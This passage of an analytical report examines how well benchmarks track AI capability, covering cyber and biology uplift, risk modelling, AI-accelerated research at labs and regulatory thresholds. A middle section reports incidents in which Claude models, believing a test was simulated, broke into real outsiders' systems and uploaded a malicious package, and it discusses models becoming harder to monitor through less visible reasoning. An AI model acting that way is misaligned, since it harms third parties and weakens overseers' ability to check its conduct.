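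General software ability was growing at about the same speed. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period. Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber ability since 2024, based on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. Up to the spring of 2026, then, the growth of general software ability was a fairly good guide to the pace in cyber.

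The levels are less reliable than the pace. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without a limit the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. Lyptus Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

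### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software before others had similar models. In AISI's tests, it succeeded on every attempt at the institute's six longest cyber tasks. AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released later that month, did almost as well. Both models far exceeded both of AISI's earlier trends, but AISI couldn't measure by how much because it had no harder tasks of that kind.

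AISI also tests whether models can take over two simulated company networks, each of which requires a long sequence of steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, which has 32 steps, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10 attempts, but with so few attempts, the difference from Mythos Preview's 6 could easily be chance. The International AI Safety Report 2026 had said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. These results made that judgement already look outdated, although AISI's networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

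An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on each skill separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, much as it builds its general index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

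Some of the early argument about the model arose because people confused two versions of it. A version from partway through development was about as good as GPT-5.5 at hacking, but the one Anthropic's partners received was much better. AISI concludes that a notable jump can happen without a new release. An evaluator who tested only the first version under each name would have missed much of this gain.

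The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the June figure at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers.

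But people were also looking much harder for flaws. Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and Epoch AI (2026) later acknowledged that greater interest in finding flaws may explain part of the rise. The security company AISLE says that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl team had reportedly already used several AI tools, so earlier models may have found most of the flaws.

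A fair test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and the same budget, then count the real flaws each one found. Without such a test, it is safest to accept Epoch AI's conclusion that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lay more in judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms. That could be a large practical gain, because it saves people from checking hundreds of useless reports.

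The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, denies that there was a jump, maintaining that the cyber abilities of models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5 follow a longstanding trend and were not unexpected. AISI's first evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, took a middle position, describing "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. These views differ less than they seem to, because a 7-month lead looks small on a chart that covers several years but can still matter. If AISI's horizon were 7 months ahead of a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, models would be handling tasks 2.8 times as long as the trend implied, and defenders would have 7 fewer months to prepare.

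### Would a general index have given warning?

The general measures reacted very differently to Mythos Preview and its relatives:

| Measure | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cyber index | Mostly exploiting flaws | About 7 months ahead of trend |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | Short, self-contained hacking tasks | Far above both earlier trends |
| METR's software time horizon | Software tasks | Doubling time changes from 4.2 to 4.0 months |
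| ECI, public models | General ability | Claude Fable 5 roughly on trend |
| ECI, Anthropic's internal version | General ability | Pace 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before |

Fable 5 is the best public stand-in for Mythos, because Anthropic released it in June as a model of the same class with added safeguards. It scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's general index, just above GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7 in April. At 14 points a year, that gain should have taken less than three weeks, but it took nearly seven, so Fable 5 was about a month behind trend by AI Impacts' formula. Measured from the previous record holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, it was almost exactly on trend.

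The public index is also too imprecise to detect small jumps reliably. The 90 per cent confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress. A 7-month jump in general ability would probably have been visible, but a 3-month jump like GPT-5.5's in cyber could have gone undetected.

Scores on Anthropic's internal index did start rising faster. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's own report on Mythos Preview, explains that Anthropic fitted one line to its models up to a chosen date and another to those after it. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep, depending on the date. Mythos Preview's score was less certain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Even a clear acceleration would have come too late to serve as a forecast, since Anthropic needed a working model to measure, and it would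 not have shown that hacking was the skill to worry about.

The best advance warning came from the cyber data. In February, two months before the announcement, AISI estimated that cyber ability was growing much faster than it had thought in November. General scores supported the broad expectation that expert-level hacking was coming soon, but gave no reason to expect it in April specifically.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

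In biology, scores on tests of general and hazardous capabilities have both risen a lot, but it is harder to tell whether they reflect what a person could do with a model's help. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the experts.

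*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites this work as evidence that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology protocols. techUK, a trade body, similarly summarises AISI's findings as showing that models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is well beyond PhD level. If test scores translated directly into help, a beginner with one of these models should have been able to do a great deal by mid-2025.

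*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a preregistered randomised trial that tested this in a real laboratory that summer. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. The novices attempted five tasks that together represented a longer virology workflow.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Evidence of a difference |
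|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% | None (p = 0.76) |
| Completed the task with the largest gap | 68.8% | 55.3% | Weak (p = 0.06) |
| Success on a typical task, pooled estimate | 1.4 times as likely | | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and probably got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers concluded that mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest benefit.

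The main result is less reassuring than it looks because so few people finished, about 4 with AI and 5 without. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or almost tripling it. If AI made each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the gains were independent, a plan that needed three such tasks in a row would be about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, and the trial can't rule out an increase of that size.

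Novices gained much more in a purely computer-based experiment. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of written or computational problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert results. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know what to ask or when to trust the answer.

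### Why high scores need not mean large uplift

The comparison group in both experiments had internet access, so even a model that answered every test question correctly might add little to what people could already find. Test questions also include the information needed to answer them, whereas a novice in a laboratory may not notice that something has gone wrong or be able to describe it to a chatbot.

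The main obstacle may be manual skill. In this invented example, success requires both a correct plan and competent work at the bench, and AI helps only with the plan:

| Person | Chance of a correct plan | Chance of competent work | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Novice with AI | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Trained person without AI | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Trained person with AI | 90% | 80% | 72% |

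The novice gains 6 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 550 people in each group, more than seven times as many as in the laboratory trial. The trained person gains 24 points from the same advice, and about 60 people in each group would be enough to detect that gain.

One reason not to be reassured by the laboratory trial is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with years of training already has the manual skill and may be stuck on a problem that a model can solve. But a model might also help experts less than novices, since a specialist who already knows the plan gains nothing from hearing it again. A trial with experts would help settle this, but it would have to recruit many busy people for months.

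A second reply is that the models were old. Participants worked between June and August 2025. That June, OpenAI's o3-pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's general index, at 147.5, and a year later Fable 5 scored 15 points higher. Laboratory trials are slow, so their results will always describe models that newer ones have surpassed. Anyone can run a written test on a new model in an afternoon, but the results may exaggerate what the model lets people do.

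Trials also measure average effects, but an attack needs only one success. If AI greatly helped only the most determined person in every 100, a trial of 153 people would probably miss the effect. For all these reasons, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn ordinary beginners into competent virologists, but only weak evidence about today's models when experts use them. The Singapore Consensus says more generally that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and some developers have said the same about their own models.

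### What a capability score leaves out

A model's danger depends on more than its capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also considers autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence and weak safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to multiply these factors into a single formula, because different routes to disaster require different factors. For example, a human attacker can do severe harm with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

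Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 show how such factors combine. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

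The harm resulted from the models' hacking ability, their internet connection and their recklessness. Without the connection, the same models could have behaved recklessly and hurt nobody. A more cautious model with the same ability might have noticed that the systems were real and stopped. A cyber benchmark measures only the ability, and one that counted successful intrusions would give a reckless model and an equally capable careful one the same score.

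Access also depends on having money to pay for tokens. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, and thinks more would have improved their results further. A well-funded attacker may therefore get considerably more out of a model than its published score suggests.

More capable models don't have stronger safeguards either. In Ren and colleagues' data, models with higher general ability were if anything slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43 for three kinds of jailbreak. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only weak to moderate correlations, of 0.33 to 0.56, among models' hazardous knowledge, their resistance to misuse and the severity of what they produced when they complied.

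A company can also restrict who uses a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this may protect people only until an open-weight model catches up. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict who uses the model or withdraw it.

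Disposition is harder to measure than ability, and a model's written reasoning, one of the main sources of evidence about it, is becoming less useful. A monitor that reads this reasoning can sometimes catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. In May 2026, AISI published a study of how well such oversight would survive further advances. A separate AISI report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Models may therefore become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and a capability score would record only the gain in capability.

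A score can also go out of date after release. Epoch AI points out that a model that can learn from its own attempts could become more capable than tests before release showed. In one of its tests, models play the same long board game repeatedly, and so far they have improved little, if at all. If that changed, a model could fail a safety test it had passed two months earlier, without any new training by its developer.

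### Chaining capability to harm

A risk model is an attempt to combine these factors by setting out the steps from a capability to a harm and estimating how likely each one is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the idea to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which divided a possible accident into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the probabilities. A well-established cybersecurity framework similarly combines the frequency of attacks, the chance that they succeed and the size of the loss.

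In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attack two large companies a year, which makes 100 attempts:

*serious attacks per year = attempts × chance of getting in × chance of spreading once in × chance of avoiding detection*

If the three chances are 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the result is 0.6 serious attacks a year. A new model that raises the chance of spreading from 20 to 60 per cent triples the expected number to 1.8. If the model also makes attacks cheap enough to double the number of attempts, the expected number doubles to 3.6. If defenders use the same model to halve the attackers' chance of avoiding detection, it falls back to 1.8. AISI's tests on simulated networks measure something close to the chance of spreading, but they don't measure how many people will try or what the defenders will do.

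Multiplying the average chance of success at each step can give a badly wrong overall chance when the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker succeeds at each one 10 per cent of the time against the half of companies with good security and 90 per cent of the time against the other half. The average for each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5 per cent. But the full attack would succeed against 72.9 per cent of the weak companies and 0.1 per cent of the strong ones, so the true average is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high.

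A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. It is a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and researchers can update it after a new test or incident. Jackson and colleagues compare one proposal that uses such networks to set risk thresholds with another that estimates the risk of particular scenarios, and find that no single approach is sufficient. Older methods assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is reasonable for a reactor valve but much less so for an AI system that people use for almost any task.

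Many of the numbers in these models also must come from expert judgement, and well-calibrated estimates are hard to get. Researchers can't check the final answer against past AI catastrophes, but they can test some of the links separately. For example, AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which should show how much an AI's success depended on nobody trying to stop it.

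## Automated AI research: value that markets do not see

When a model helps its developer build the next model, research speeds up, but no customer pays for the gain. Until a better product goes on sale, the developer's accounts show only the cost of the computing power. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was already using AI output that would have cost a customer more than $600 a day, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). At that rate, the total over 250 working days is more than $150,000 per researcher.

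Speeding up AI research is also a dangerous capability, because it brings more dangerous models sooner and leaves less time to prepare safeguards. AI can speed up research well before it does research by itself. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

Outsiders may learn of the speed-up late. Kwa (2026), an analysis by a METR researcher, puts Anthropic's code output per person in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level. In the first quarter of 2026, when staff had Claude Mythos Preview, it was 5.8 times the 2021–2024 level. Anthropic did not announce the model until April.

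### Four quantities that people confuse

| Quantity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Whether the code was worth writing; all research work other than coding |
| Time saved per task | How much of the job consists of such tasks |
| Share of research led by AI | How fast or how useful that research is |
| Speed-up of overall progress | Whether AI caused it |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to count and the least informative. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. But if a programmer still writes 100 lines a day and an AI adds 400 that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the AI's share is 80 per cent even though the programmer has saved no time.

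Time saved per task is hard to measure because people are bad at judging it. In METR's trial of early 2025 models, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. A year later, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that their output was four times what it would have been without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the survey does not clearly correspond to any particular definition of a speed-up. METR had similar doubts about an earlier Anthropic survey, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no".

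The share of research led by AI is a more relevant measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. But the estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and leading a quarter of the work needn't mean producing a quarter of the results. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what coding agents wrote in August.

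### From faster coding to faster progress

A simple calculation shows how a large speed-up in most of the work can shrink when applied to the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster but doesn't affect the rest. The 80 days become 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 days:

*speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6*

Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 5.

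If AI does 80 per cent of the coding, the overall speed-up is smaller still, because researchers also think, write and run experiments. If coding takes half their time, AI speeds up only 40 per cent of the job. If AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 10), or about 1.6, times faster.

Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, which faster researchers don't create. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises the labour speed-up to the power 0.55 to estimate the research speed-up when computing power is unchanged. A labour speed-up of 1.6 gives a research speed-up of about 1.3, so an AI that does four-fifths of the coding at ten times human speed might make overall progress less than a third faster. With the original figure of 3.6, the formula gives 2.0.

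Kwa thinks the effect at Anthropic is larger than this kind of calculation implies. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, and coding took half of people's time, even instant coding could at most have doubled code output. So extra code must partly replace other work, perhaps because researchers run more experiments and spend less time deciding which to run. Under a standard economic formula that allows this, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, and overall progress by a factor of 1.8.

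That estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa's central estimate, admittedly shaky, is that AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same function. On that estimate, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and researchers' output roughly doubles. People may also be producing code because it has become fun. Kwa settles on a roughly 2.5-fold increase in researchers' output, but notes that others at METR disagree.

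Greenblatt's formula implies that AI must speed up researchers' labour 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress, while Cotra's estimate is closer to tenfold. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. Compute is still growing at its old rate, so algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which fits Cotra's estimate, though such reports have a poor record. A company whose researchers worked four times as fast would already have doubled its rate of progress by Greenblatt's estimate, but would be far from doing so by Cotra's.

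### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure overall progress inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not test the unreleased models itself or ask to.

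METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the result depends on how one analyses it:

| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
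| Internal index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Internal index, other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Allowing for a jump at Mythos (dprkay) | 1.6 to 1.7 |

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace of progress has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have sped up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, not 2. METR also thinks other factors probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

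Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra notes that the cuts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they also include its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore debate the benchmark trend but have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

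There are some grounds for that trust. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR relies on donations. Its staff also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not looking to confirm a view they already held. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

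In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

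### Did reinforcement learning simply arrive late?

A rival explanation is that Anthropic got its big gains from reinforcement learning in late 2025, about a year after OpenAI's first reasoning models. If so, METR compared periods before and after Anthropic fully used reinforcement learning, and found a one-off gain that owed little to AI assistance. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that some of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier to make, and gives reinforcement learning as the example.

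The estimate that includes all developers' models fits this explanation fairly well. When the baseline includes OpenAI's faster progress in 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's later progress looks less exceptional, and the ratio drops from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the ratio could also have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

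Timing also counts against giving AI all the credit. A new model can't improve scores immediately, because researchers need time to learn to use it and their ideas then have to go through training. dprkay points out that an acceleration beginning in late 2025 therefore can't be due to Mythos, and would have to start with Claude Opus 4.5. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted by METR, two name it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. Another favours a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published text.

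But late reinforcement learning doesn't fully explain the speedup. In dprkay's charts, Anthropic's recent pace is about 29 points a year, which at METR's ratio implies about 15 a year beforehand. The public index has risen by 14 a year since reasoning models appeared. If the two scales are comparable, which isn't certain, Anthropic was already keeping up with the leaders before its scores sped up, and had no slow period to recover from. METR also saw how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, and still attributed most of the speedup to AI.

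The two explanations make different predictions. *METR Time Horizons*, published earlier in 2026, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute and can no longer grow faster than the total. AI assistance should increase as the models improve. So far the acceleration hasn't faded. According to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. If the pace is still double in late 2027, reinforcement learning will be a much less convincing explanation.

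### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published data on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff, and the results are far below what benchmark trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimated METR-style time horizons from the models' scores on the general index and compared them with horizons calculated from the companies' data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

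The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results:

| Estimated human time for the task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these figures, with the middle of each band as the task length, gives a rough check on Naam. The 80 per cent horizon in October is about 16 minutes, reasonably close to Naam's 12, and the 50 per cent horizon is about 2 hours and 13 minutes. Since March, the 80 per cent horizon has grown by only about a third, while the 50 per cent horizon has grown 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, compared with 3.6 months in METR's latest benchmark estimate. Naam's claim that AI is improving much more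 slowly on real work than on benchmarks therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. That figure is also the less certain of the two, because it comes from extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table.

Naam answers the objections that the general index isn't the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal, because METR's benchmark contains only tasks that somebody can do. If one request in six can't succeed because the idea was bad or the data don't exist, an agent must complete 96 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. On the example curve given earlier for a model with a two-hour horizon, the horizon at 96 per cent success is one-eighth of the horizon at 80 per cent.

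The unit of time may also differ. METR's own staff were at least five times as fast as its outside contractors, and benchmark horizons are closer to the contractors' hours. If OpenAI's estimates are in its own researchers' hours, this difference and the impossible tasks could together account for a 33-fold gap. Nobody has measured either effect at OpenAI, so the calculation shows only that such a gap could arise even if the benchmarks measure models' abilities correctly.

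Benchmarks overstate models' abilities in other ways, though. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software tasks. Of its attempts, 38 per cent passed the automated tests, but none of those that METR reviewed was good enough to merge as it stood. The faults included missing documentation and inadequate testing. That model is now very old, but someone inside a company still has to fix such faults.

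Counting only unaided successes has the opposite bias, because an agent that needs one hint can still save hours. In the six months before OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Success also varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeed at 79 per cent of training-run monitoring tasks but fail at three-quarters of complex coding tasks for running models.

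Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some components. This is more cautious than METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Both can be true, since they concern different companies and a laboratory can automate many components without much overall speed-up if people still have to do the work in between.

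### Which measurements would link benchmarks to research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, provides a model of how better AI translates into faster research. The result depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. If *γ* is the share, *C* is how much more work AI does per dollar than people, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then for a fixed budget:

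*speed-up = (γ × C^(σ − 1) + 1 − γ) to the power 1 ÷ (σ − 1)*

Jones writes the bottleneck term differently, but the formula is equivalent. With an elasticity of zero, when no task can replace another, it reduces to the simple calculation above. The table assumes that AI does 80 per cent of research tasks:

| Elasticity | AI 10 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
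| 0.25 | 4.2 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |

Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for ordinary software, while Kwa considers about 0.5 the lowest plausible value at Anthropic. The difference hardly matters while AI is ten times as productive as people, but as AI gets much better, it determines whether research goes about eight times or 25 times as fast. Benchmarks mostly measure how good AI is at particular tasks, so they provide very little information about the elasticity, which will matter most.

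To estimate the share of research tasks that AI can do, a company needs a list of everything its researchers do, weighted by the time each activity takes, and a record of which activities AI completes acceptably. OpenAI has begun to sort its agents' work by activity, using an Epoch AI classification that runs from deciding what to study to communicating the results. A benchmark that covers only coding can't show that AI is poor at choosing research directions.

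Measuring productivity requires comparing AI with people on the same tasks, including the cost of checking the AI's work and of its failures. Existing benchmarks rarely allow this comparison. METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI research ability report either no human results or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours, and often use problems unlike those at the frontier.

One of Jones's results is a partial short cut. In the short run, a small improvement in AI speeds up research in proportion to the share of the research budget spent on machines. If that share is 30 per cent, making all the machines 10 per cent more productive speeds up research by about 3 per cent. Companies know what they spend, and OpenAI's November report compares the cost of agents with the cost of staff. But Jones's "machines" include all research equipment, so anyone using this result would have to separate spending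 on experiments from spending on AI that does the research.

The elasticity is the hardest to measure. Davidson argues that METR's result already rules out the strictest bottlenecks, because progress roughly doubled while compute grew no faster than before. Experiments could still become the constraint later, as researchers produce ideas faster than they can test them. A direct test would take AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a few months and compare their results with other teams' results. It may soon be too late to run such a test, since METR has already had to give up a randomised trial with software developers because too many were unwilling to work without AI.

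## What laws, companies and evaluators monitor

The laws and safety policies of late 2026 depend mainly on training compute and on tests of dangerous capabilities, and rarely on features such as context windows or modalities. Features are easy to track because product pages list them, but a government that relied mainly on them would get many false alarms. Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found were in features, and most of those had nothing to do with danger. The reliance on compute is a more serious problem, because compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

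### An inventory of triggers

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets basic duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also classify a model this way based on criteria in Annex XIII.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the heavier duties. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

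SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds they set themselves and to comply with it, so company policies now have some legal weight. The main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Trigger | Legal or policy text | Kind | What it would miss |
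|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10²⁵ operations in training | AI Act, Article 51 | Input | Efficiently trained models |
| Over 10²³ operations, and generates language, images or video | Commission guidelines | Input and feature | Models with other outputs |
| Parameters, data, training cost, energy | AI Act, Annex XIII | Input | Efficiently trained models |
| Modalities and tools | AI Act, Annex XIII | Feature | How well the model uses them |
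| Benchmarks, adaptability, autonomy | AI Act, Annex XIII | Performance | Abilities nobody tested |
| 10,000 business users; number of end users | AI Act, Annex XIII | Value, weakly | Models used only internally |
| Over 10²⁶ operations in training | SB 53; RAISE Act | Input | Efficiently trained models |
| Revenue above $500 million | SB 53; RAISE Act | Value, in form | Dangerous models from small firms |
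| Serious help with biological or chemical weapons | All three company frameworks | Performance | Gains made after testing |
| Serious help with cyberattacks | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | Performance | Gains made after testing |
| AI progress twice as fast as before | Anthropic | Performance or value | Dangers that need no speed-up |
| A generation of progress in a fifth of the time | OpenAI | Performance or value | Smaller speed-ups |
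| AI progress substantially faster than before | Google DeepMind | Performance or value | Dangers that need no speed-up |

The last three triggers measure how fast models improve, as a stand-in for how productive AI has made the company's researchers, so they could count as either performance or value measures.

The UK's AI Security Institute isn't in the table because it has no triggers. It publishes trends in performance, such as the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. It also tests models' knowledge of biology and chemistry and the strength of their safeguards. No British law requires a developer to do anything when one of these trends turns upwards.

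### Where features count

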